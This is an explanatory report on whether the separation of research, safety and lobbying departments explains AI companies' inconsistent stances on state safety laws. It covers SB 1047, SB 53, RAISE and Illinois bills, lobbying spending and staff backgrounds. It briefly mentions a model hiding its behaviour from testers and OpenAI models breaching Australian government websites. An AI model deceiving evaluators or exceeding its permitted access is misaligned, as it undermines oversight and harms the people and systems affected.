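# Research, safety and lobbying as separate departments in AI companies, and whether the separation explains their inconsistent politics

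## AI companies' warnings, lobbying and the laws in dispute

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their researchers warn that such models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or could escape human control. Their lobbyists have at times opposed or weakened rules aimed at the same dangers. One explanation is that research and lobbying are separate departments, and nobody makes them agree.

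OpenAI's conduct in 2023 and 2024 shows the mismatch. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI, as Goldman (2024) recalls in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three co-founders from OpenAI's technical side, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, also signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement.

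Fifteen months later, on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers to guard their largest models against mass-casualty disasters. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. He endorsed the bill's safety goal but argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, and that a Californian law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon did mention the bill's safety protocols and proposed state board, but he objected to a state running them.

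Someone can fear extinction and still prefer a federal law to a Californian one, but no federal law was close. Goldman reported in July 2024 that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after that year's elections. In his letter, Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As described there, they would have backed a government AI safety institute, widened access to research resources and paid for AI education, but would not have required developers to do anything. In practice, opposing SB 1047 therefore meant relying on voluntary commitments for the time being.

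### Who does what inside a frontier developer

State laws now define a frontier developer by computing power. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, and most of the duties fall on these companies.

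Safety researchers are technical staff who study how AI systems fail, how people misuse them and how they might escape control. In a typical week, one of them might design and run a test of whether a new model helps a novice make a pathogen, look for ways around the model's safeguards, and write up the results for colleagues deciding whether to release it. Policy researchers study what governments could do about such results, such as which models a law should cover or how an outside auditor could check a company's claims. They mostly write papers and memos. Some companies place them with the researchers and others with the lobbyists, so it is not possible to tell from their job title alone which department they work for.

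Government-affairs staff, whose department OpenAI calls Global Affairs, represent the company to lawmakers and officials. They read new bills and amendments, meet legislators' aides, clear positions with lawyers and executives, and draft letters or prepare witnesses. Their work follows the legislature's calendar, which can be hectic. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of one AI bill, shows that the Senate set a committee deadline in mid-March and had moved it three times by mid-May. A six-month safety study will not fit such a schedule unless somebody has planned for it.

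Organizational separation means that research and government affairs have different staff, managers and routines. The term describes only this structure, whether or not it affects a company's politics.

### Channels of influence and what the public can see

Companies lobby most directly through in-house lobbyists, employees who meet legislators and their aides. They also hire outside firms, which sell contacts and local knowledge and usually serve many clients. Wiener told Goldman that the industry had hired "some excellent lobbyists" on SB 1047 who tried to engage constructively.

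Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and companies with in-house lobbyists must register and file public quarterly reports once their lobbying passes a modest threshold. Each report lists the money spent or earned, the lobbyists' names, the bills and issues, and the chambers or agencies contacted. Filers don't have to say whether the client wanted a bill to pass or fail. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time over three months, so a chief executive can spend a day with senators without registering. The Act covers only federal lobbying. Most of the disputed bills were state bills, and each state has its own rules for lobbying its legislature.

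Trade associations lobby for a whole industry, so a company can pay for a position without signing it. The day after OpenAI's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the bill (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). An association can also disagree with the largest developers. In May 2026 a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the compulsory audits in an Illinois bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Associations disclose their federal lobbying costs, but they generally need not publish what each member paid.

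Written submissions and testimony are more useful to an outsider because they contain reasons. Examples are Kwon's letter and the testimony that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs gave to an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026. The federal Act does not treat committee testimony, or comments that an agency invites on a draft rule, as lobbying contacts, presumably because both are already on the public record. The public does not see a private memo to a legislator or a marked-up draft of a bill unless somebody releases it.

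A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It must give the Federal Election Commission the name of every donor who contributes more than $200, and it must ask individual donors for their employer and report it. An executive's gift therefore becomes public, but the filing does not show whether the executive gave in a personal capacity or on the company's behalf.

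Nonprofit advocacy groups are the least transparent. A "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby and buy political advertising, generally without having to tell the public who funds it. If it gives money to a super PAC, the filing usually names the organization but not its funders. The lobbying sums that companies report are therefore a minimum.

### The laws in dispute

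SB 1047 went furthest. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

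SB 53 became law exactly a year after that veto and took effect on January 1, 2026. It replaces most of the earlier bill's duties of care with disclosure requirements, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

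New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way, but within a single law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions. The amendments removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a requirement for yearly independent audits, and protections for employees who reported safety concerns. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%. The amended law largely matches California's disclosure rules but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

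Illinois considered two very different bills in 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies backed opposite sides. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded a developer from liability if its model caused or materially enabled 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The publishing requirement would not have applied to a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, with no floor vote on record.

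SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the Californian model and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the frameworks and audits follow a year later. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, pointed out to Dougherty that an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, even if that framework is poor.

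The table lists the terms on which these measures differ most. The figures for New York and for California's current penalty come from Cooley, the penalties in SB 315 come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the rest come from the bill texts.

| Measure | Scale of harm it addresses | Independent audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty (first violation, then later ones) |
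|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million in damage | Yearly from 2026 | 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Yearly | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
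| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 3444 (stalled) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None | None | None set |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Two of these laws omit audits and a third requires them again, but none of the three restores the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A company that fought SB 1047 and later accepted SB 53 or SB 315 may therefore not have changed its mind, because the later law was lighter.

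Federal law could override all of these laws, which is known as federal preemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. Congress had passed nothing comparable by July, when Pritzker complained at the signing of SB 315 that it had been unwilling to act. A preempting statute could replace the state laws with a strong national standard, or remove them and put little in their place. It matters a good deal which of these a company means when it asks for "a federal framework".

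### Cause, accompaniment or excuse

A company can oppose a safety bill without being inconsistent. Newsom shared the aim of SB 1047 and still vetoed it. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes supporters and opponents as generally wanting both safety and innovation, but disagreeing over how likely and how near the harms were. The inconsistency that needs explaining arises when a company says that a risk is grave and that governments should act on it, then works against a measure that would do so and offers no alternative of similar strength.

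The separation of departments may cause that inconsistency, merely accompany it, or make it easier to excuse. If separation is the cause, lobbyists are taking positions that the company's leaders would not have chosen had they known what the researchers know, and joining the departments would change what the company tells legislators. If separation only accompanies the inconsistency, both have other causes. Most large companies separate research from lobbying, and a company with a strong commercial reason to avoid liability may lobby against it however it organizes its departments. If separation is an excuse, executives choose the position knowingly, and the separation lets them, and perhaps their researchers, treat it as another department's responsibility. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company at different times.

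Outsiders can sometimes find out who approved a lobbying position, whether safety researchers saw it beforehand, and what happened if they objected, though they cannot rerun the campaign with the departments merged. Only a little of this information is public for the SB 1047 letter. The chief strategy officer signed it, so it is hard to see the letter as the work of lobbyists acting without executive oversight. It is not clear from the letter whether any safety researcher read a draft.

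## How much lobbying has grown since 2023

Federal law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI began lobbying the federal government only in 2023, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, which was more than it had spent in all of 2025. Both companies still spend far less than Meta.

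### Federal spending

The first table shows the federal lobbying totals that the two companies reported themselves.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26 million (last quarter only) | $0.28 million (uncertain) |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $0.72 million |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | $3.13 million |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |

OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Ithildin, a little-known research website whose quarterly numbers match those in the press where the two overlap. Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2025 come from LegiList, an index of lobbying filings, and the 2026 figures come from a Financial Times (2026) article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* carried in Arabic. Anthropic's figures for 2023 and 2024 are less certain. PowerMap (2026) puts its 2023 spending at $280,000, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded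 as it clashed with Trump administration* puts it at $210,000. PowerMap also seems to list Meta's 2025 total under 2024, although its 2024 figure for OpenAI is right.

OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in the last quarter of 2023 to $510,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and $890,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Its annual total rose almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 total covers only one quarter. Anthropic's quarterly spending grew faster, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later.

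The second table sets recent quarters beside those of four larger companies, in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | – | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

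For the larger companies, the first three rows draw on Axios reports: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The last row comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Microsoft's figure for early 2026 is an estimate calculated from the 13% rise The Next Web reported for the following quarter.

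The growth comes mostly from newcomers catching up. Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025. A year later, its quarterly spending was more than a tenth lower. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million, a little over half of Meta's total. The eight largest US defense contractors spent $19.68 million that quarter, according to The Next Web.

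The table stops at June 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Individual third-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are missing, and the combined figure for the three does not fit the earlier rows. The way companies calculate their totals helps explain the mismatch.

### How a company calculates its quarterly total

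A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends about $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm must register once it earns about $3,500 a quarter from any one client. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and meet the working-time test. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so news stories about lobbying cluster in late January, April, July and October.

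A lobbying contact is a communication with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive branch official about legislation, rules, contracts or similar business. A company must report what it spends on these contacts and on the planning and preparation behind them, including any research it intended for that use when the work was done. If a safety researcher spends a day writing a briefing for a meeting with a senator, the company must include the cost of that day. It does not have to include the cost of a six-month study written for publication, even if a lobbyist later gives the senator a copy.

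Filers complete only one of the form's two lines for money, as Anthropic did in its *Lobbying Report* (2026). Lobbying firms enter their income from a client. Companies that lobby for themselves enter their expenses, which under the official guidance include payments to outside lobbying firms, even though those firms file their own reports.

Suppose a company spends $90,000 in a quarter on its lobbyists' pay and overheads, $10,000 on other employees who prepare material for them, and $60,000 on an outside lobbying firm. The company reports $160,000 in expenses, and the firm reports $60,000 in income from the company. Adding the two reports gives $220,000, which counts the firm's fee twice.

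Outside firms' fees are easy to count twice because the database lists the firms' reports separately from the company's own. Ithildin adds the $1.94 million reported by three outside firms to the $5.01 million OpenAI reported for late 2023 to 2025, for a total of about $6.95 million. If OpenAI followed the guidance and included those fees in its own reports, the correct total is $5.01 million. The Washington Examiner may have made a similar mistake. It gives Anthropic's spending in the last two quarters of 2025 as $1.18 million and $1.1 million, but Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000.

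Companies also have some choice over how they define lobbying. They may use the definitions in the lobbying law, as Anthropic did in the first quarter of 2026, or those in the tax code, which include some state lobbying and some appeals to the public. Two companies that do the same things can therefore report different totals.

Lobbying totals for large companies also depend on whether they include subsidiaries, which may file separately. Axios reports that Google spent $2.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, while *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gives $4.13 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both figures can be right, because the second includes Alphabet's subsidiaries.

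### The third quarter of 2026

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so between July and September, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But the totals reported at the time were $1.2 million for OpenAI, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.25 million for Nvidia, which add up to only $4.42 million and leave roughly $1.7 million unexplained.

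One of the companies might have corrected its second-quarter report upward after July. Such corrections are common, and Anthropic made a small one in 2025, from $910,000 to $920,000. But a correction to one quarter would not explain why POGO's other comparisons have the same problem. POGO also found that spending was 61% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, while the companies' own totals for that quarter add up to about $3.8 million.

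There is also a gap over the longer period. POGO counts about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, which leaves around $18 million for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $8.6 million for those two years. Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold to almost $5 million in 2025, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, so it spent between $5 million and $6 million over the two years. The three companies' total is therefore about $14 million, which is about $4 million less than the $18 million derived from POGO's count.

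A difference in method would explain this better than a correction. The most likely difference is that POGO added the outside firms' income to the companies' own totals. The amounts are plausible for 2025. OpenAI's three outside firms received a little over $200,000 a quarter on average, and the Washington Examiner's figures for Anthropic exceed the company's own by $170,000 and $260,000. Nvidia also hired outside firms. The second quarter of 2026 is harder to explain this way because the fees would have had to double in nine months. That is possible when companies are hiring new firms, but it can't be confirmed without the individual filings.

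POGO's growth rates may still be sound if it used the same method for every quarter. But comparing its $7.5 million with the earlier $4.42 million, which was calculated using a different method, would misleadingly show a 70% rise in three months, about three times the rate POGO reports.

### Staff and offices

OpenAI's Global Affairs department had three people at the beginning of 2023. By 2024 it had 35 and planned to reach 50 by the end of that year, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, which cites the Financial Times. It is unclear whether the department reached 50 or how large it is now.

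OpenAI has kept hiring for its policy team. In April 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that the company had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that in September it added three people to work on state policy, including one to oversee the Northeast. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been opening offices in Washington, according to AI Directory (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article.

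The reform group Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 307 registered federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) lists 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, so about half of the total worked for two companies that were lobbying long before ChatGPT.

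Many of the 307 lobbyists work for outside firms. At least 30 are at firms that represent two or more of the six companies, and others are at firms that represent only one. Anthropic's own report for the third quarter of 2025 named four in-house lobbyists, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. An outside lobbyist with a dozen clients counts as one person in these tallies, the same as an employee who lobbies only for one company.

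The two kinds of count can also change independently. Global Affairs can hire a speechwriter, someone to follow European law and a manager for state campaigns without adding a federal lobbyist. A company can also add ten lobbyists at once by signing a contract with a large firm, without enlarging its own department.

More companies of every kind now lobby on AI. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI, apparently in 2025. That was a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 170% more than three years earlier, TechCentral.ie reports. Most represent neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Record labels, publishers and hospitals also have interests in AI, which often conflict with the developers' interests.

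### What the totals leave out

State lobbying is the most serious omission from the federal figures. OpenAI's federal spending fell from $480,000 to $430,000 in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter in which the company wrote to oppose SB 1047 in California. Someone who had only the federal figures would think the company was less politically active that summer.

A company's lobbying total may include the share of its trade-association dues used for lobbying, but it does not show which association received the money. Some of these associations are rapidly increasing their lobbying spending. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios.

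Spending on advice and publicity can stay out of lobbying records. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes TurbineOne, a defense AI company that works on its AI messaging with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose its fees. Nor does anyone have to disclose spending on public relations, most advertising or policy papers written for the public. A frontier developer could double or halve its spending on policy research without changing its reported lobbying total.

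Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is about twelve times what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026, although many of the donors belong to neither company.

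Industry-wide totals can also be too high. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. It counted income from any report that mentioned one of a long list of terms, including "big data" and "robotics". Firms do not have to divide their income by issue, so a client's full payment would count if the report mentioned AI, even if the client paid mainly for help with taxes. But the total excludes what companies spent on their own lobbyists.

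### Growth and political positions

We can't infer a company's position from growth in its lobbying budget. In 2025 Congress considered a measure that would in effect have barred states from regulating AI. The Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI and Google pushed for it and that Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their lobbying spending in the second and third quarters of that year, and Anthropic's increase was much larger.

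POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight, which critics of the industry sometimes overlook. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a good part of the money in these tables came from Anthropic, which has supported state safety laws. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in 2025 and in each of the first two quarters of 2026, though it may not have spent all of that money supporting those laws.

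Much of the recent growth has other causes. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its lobbying report for that quarter lists defense procurement and acceptable-use policy among its subjects. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Almost any company would lobby more after that, whatever it thought about safety audits. OpenAI's subjects in the same period included copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Neither company has to disclose how much it spent on each subject.

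Higher spending also doesn't mean that a company has changed its mind. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when it was spending less than half a million dollars a quarter on federal lobbying, and later supported Illinois's SB 315 when it was spending more than twice that. The simpler reading is that the company's lobbying budget is a poor guide to its attitude toward safety laws, rather than that lobbying made it friendlier to them.

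The staff numbers are more direct evidence of organizational separation, but they aren't conclusive. Growing from three people to 35 made separation possible at OpenAI, since three people can hardly form a department with its own managers and routines. Growth may also have made cooperation easier, because a larger department can spare someone to read the safety research and talk to the researchers. A company with no lobbyists of its own could be even more divided if it left its lobbying to an outside firm that had no contact with its researchers.

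## Who does the lobbying and whom they answer to

Most people who lead lobbying at AI companies made their careers in government, election campaigns or older technology companies, and hardly any came from AI research. At OpenAI in late 2026, lobbyists and safety researchers probably shared no manager below the chief executive. Anthropic reportedly kept some of its researchers and lobbyists in one division until it reorganized in March 2026.

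### Careers at OpenAI

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has run its policy work since August 2024. In the 1990s he worked in the Clinton White House, where he and a colleague answered questions about the Whitewater affair by overwhelming reporters with documents, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. In 2015 he became head of policy at Airbnb, where he mobilized hosts and customers against Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure that threatened the company's business there. He moved to a cryptocurrency investment firm in 2022 and joined the board of the exchange Coinbase in 2024.

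Lehane had been advising Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year before the company hired him, including when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, according to Reuters' *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpeanAI, The Information reports*. Lapowsky writes in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane joined in early 2024 as vice president of public works and took over policy that August. Given that history, he is unlikely to have misunderstood what Altman wanted from him, although Altman may not have checked every position he took.

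His predecessor, Anna Makanju, had also been an official in a Democratic administration, Obama's, and an executive at a technology company, Meta. But her approach was much more conciliatory, and she sat behind Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2023 where he proposed licensing AI developers. A background in Democratic politics and the technology industry therefore can't by itself explain OpenAI's turn against regulation.

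Lehane's arrival doesn't fully explain it either. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the policy job. The dates fit, since the company sent its letter against the bill nine days before the press reported his appointment. But he had been at the company for months by then and may have influenced the decision from his earlier post.

OpenAI has since hired many more people from politics. The table lists ten policy leaders and advisers, with the date each took the job or the date OpenAI or the press announced it. Besides Lapowsky, it draws on Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025), The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026), a September 2026 Axios report on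 the state policy team, and OpenAI's announcement about Dan Driscoll.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Government or political work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Makanju | Head of policy until August 2024 | Obama administration | Meta |
| Chris Lehane | Head of policy from August 2024 | Clinton White House | Airbnb, cryptocurrency |
| Aaron Chatterji | Chief economist, 2024 | Commerce Department under Biden | University professor |
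| George Osborne | Head of OpenAI for Countries, December 2025 | UK finance minister | Newspaper editing, banking |
| Ann O'Leary | Vice president of global policy, January 2026 | Chief of staff to Governor Newsom | Law firm |
| Dean Ball | Leader of the Strategic Futures team, June 2026 | AI adviser in the Trump White House | Think tanks |
| Jessica Schumer | Policy and partnerships in the Northeast, September 2026 | Council of Economic Advisers under Obama | Amazon |
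| Caulder Harvill-Childs | Policy and partnerships in the Southeast, September 2026 | Staff of Georgia's Republican House speaker | Meta |
| Thomas MacLellan | State cyber defense policy, September 2026 | National Governors Association | Cybersecurity companies |
| Dan Driscoll | Senior counselor for national security, November 2026 | Secretary of the Army | Finance |

Nine of the ten had held government jobs, and the tenth, MacLellan, had worked for the association of state governors. Five had worked for other technology companies, and none came from technical AI research.

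These proportions are probably too high for the department as a whole, because the press is more likely to report the hiring of a former minister than that of a junior analyst. Some of the ten also aren't lobbyists. Chatterji studies the economy, and Osborne helps governments plan AI infrastructure. But of the six whose jobs are plainly government affairs (Makanju, Lehane, O'Leary, Schumer, Harvill-Childs and MacLellan), five had worked in government and five in technology, so the pattern holds among them too.

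The hires come from both parties. Schumer is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, while Ball and Driscoll served under Trump. Others come from outside the establishment. *The viral leftist teens of Campaign 2020 work for OpenAI now* (Brown, 2026) follows two organizers who, as teenagers, ran former senator Mike Gravel's left-wing presidential campaign largely through his Twitter account.

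Some policy heads do not stay long. The Straits Times reported that Sanghyun Lee, who led OpenAI's policy work in Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia, was leaving after six months (*OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*, 2026). The company had just apologized because its models had breached Australian government websites. A policy head needs a researcher's help to explain that kind of incident to officials.

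### What former officials bring and what they may lack

A former official can often get a meeting that a stranger can't. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about their subjects as before, so clients had evidently been paying a good deal for the connection.

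Former officials also know procedure, such as which committee will take up a bill, when it can still be amended and which aide is drafting it. OpenAI's state campaign depends on this knowledge. Axios reports that because Congress rarely passes technology laws, Lehane has tried to get large states to adopt similar rules that together work as a national standard, which he calls "reverse federalism". This strategy requires people who understand several legislatures, which helps explain why the company hired regional managers.

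OpenAI hires outsiders for some of this local knowledge. In Illinois, it retained Zephyr Government Strategies, according to Revolving Door Project. The group also found that OpenAI reported spending more than $300,000 on lobbying in California for the 2025–2026 legislative session and nearly $140,000 in New York for 2025.

Campaign staff know how to build coalitions, sometimes with opponents. In the fall of 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-safety advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on AI. OpenAI responded with a weaker measure, which Common Sense called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The two then agreed on a joint proposal. Lapowsky writes that Common Sense's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had known Lehane for years, and that Lehane had once been a strategist for Steyer's brother. Those ties may have made the agreement easier to reach. Other child-safety groups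 objected to it.

These careers do not teach how AI models fail. A former chief of staff can see that a bill requires an incident report within 72 hours, but may not know whether the bill's definition of an incident covers a model that hides its behavior from testers. Somebody has to ask a researcher, and the lobbyist has to know enough to see that the question needs asking. Lobbyists' careers may also reward contacts more than knowledge of a subject. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when legislators changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to new issues.

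Previous experience could also mislead lobbyists about the stakes. A company that loses a fight over short-term rentals loses money, and it can usually try again at the next election. A lobbyist trained in such fights might treat a safety bill as one more cost to reduce, even if colleagues in research think the danger is irreversible. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. An anonymous former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI's staff before Lehane were high-minded people who took the company's mission seriously, and recalled their alarm on reading about his part in the cryptocurrency industry's election campaigns. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, answered that the company does "greatly value and rely on technical input" when it forms policy positions. We can't tell from either statement how often lobbyists consulted researchers.

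The gap is also narrower for some staff. MacLellan has more than 20 years of experience in cybersecurity and public policy, and Ball wrote about AI policy before he entered the White House. Researchers also have blind spots, such as the legislature's calendar.

No one seems to have published a figure for the share of AI lobbyists who once worked in government. Federal filings would give a partial count, because a company must state whether each lobbyist held a post in Congress, the White House or the senior ranks of the executive branch during the previous 20 years. But that count would miss several people in the table. Lehane left the White House more than 20 years before he joined OpenAI, and O'Leary's job with Newsom and Harvill-Childs's job in Georgia were in state government.

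People, including some researchers, also move from AI companies into government, so political experience and technical knowledge are sometimes combined, though not always inside the company. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Michael Kratsios left the data company Scale AI to become the White House's science and technology director in 2025.

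### Reporting lines at OpenAI

It isn't publicly clear whom Lehane reports to. He was a member of the executive team when he took the policy job, according to Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024). He still held the post in November 2026, when Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (2026) described a memo by Lehane on AI in the next presidential election. Several layers of managers work below him. OpenAI's July 2026 notice, *U.S. State Policy & Partnerships Manager, Global Affairs*, advertised a job under the head of US state policy and partnerships.

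The safety researchers' reporting line is better documented. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen presumably reports to Altman.

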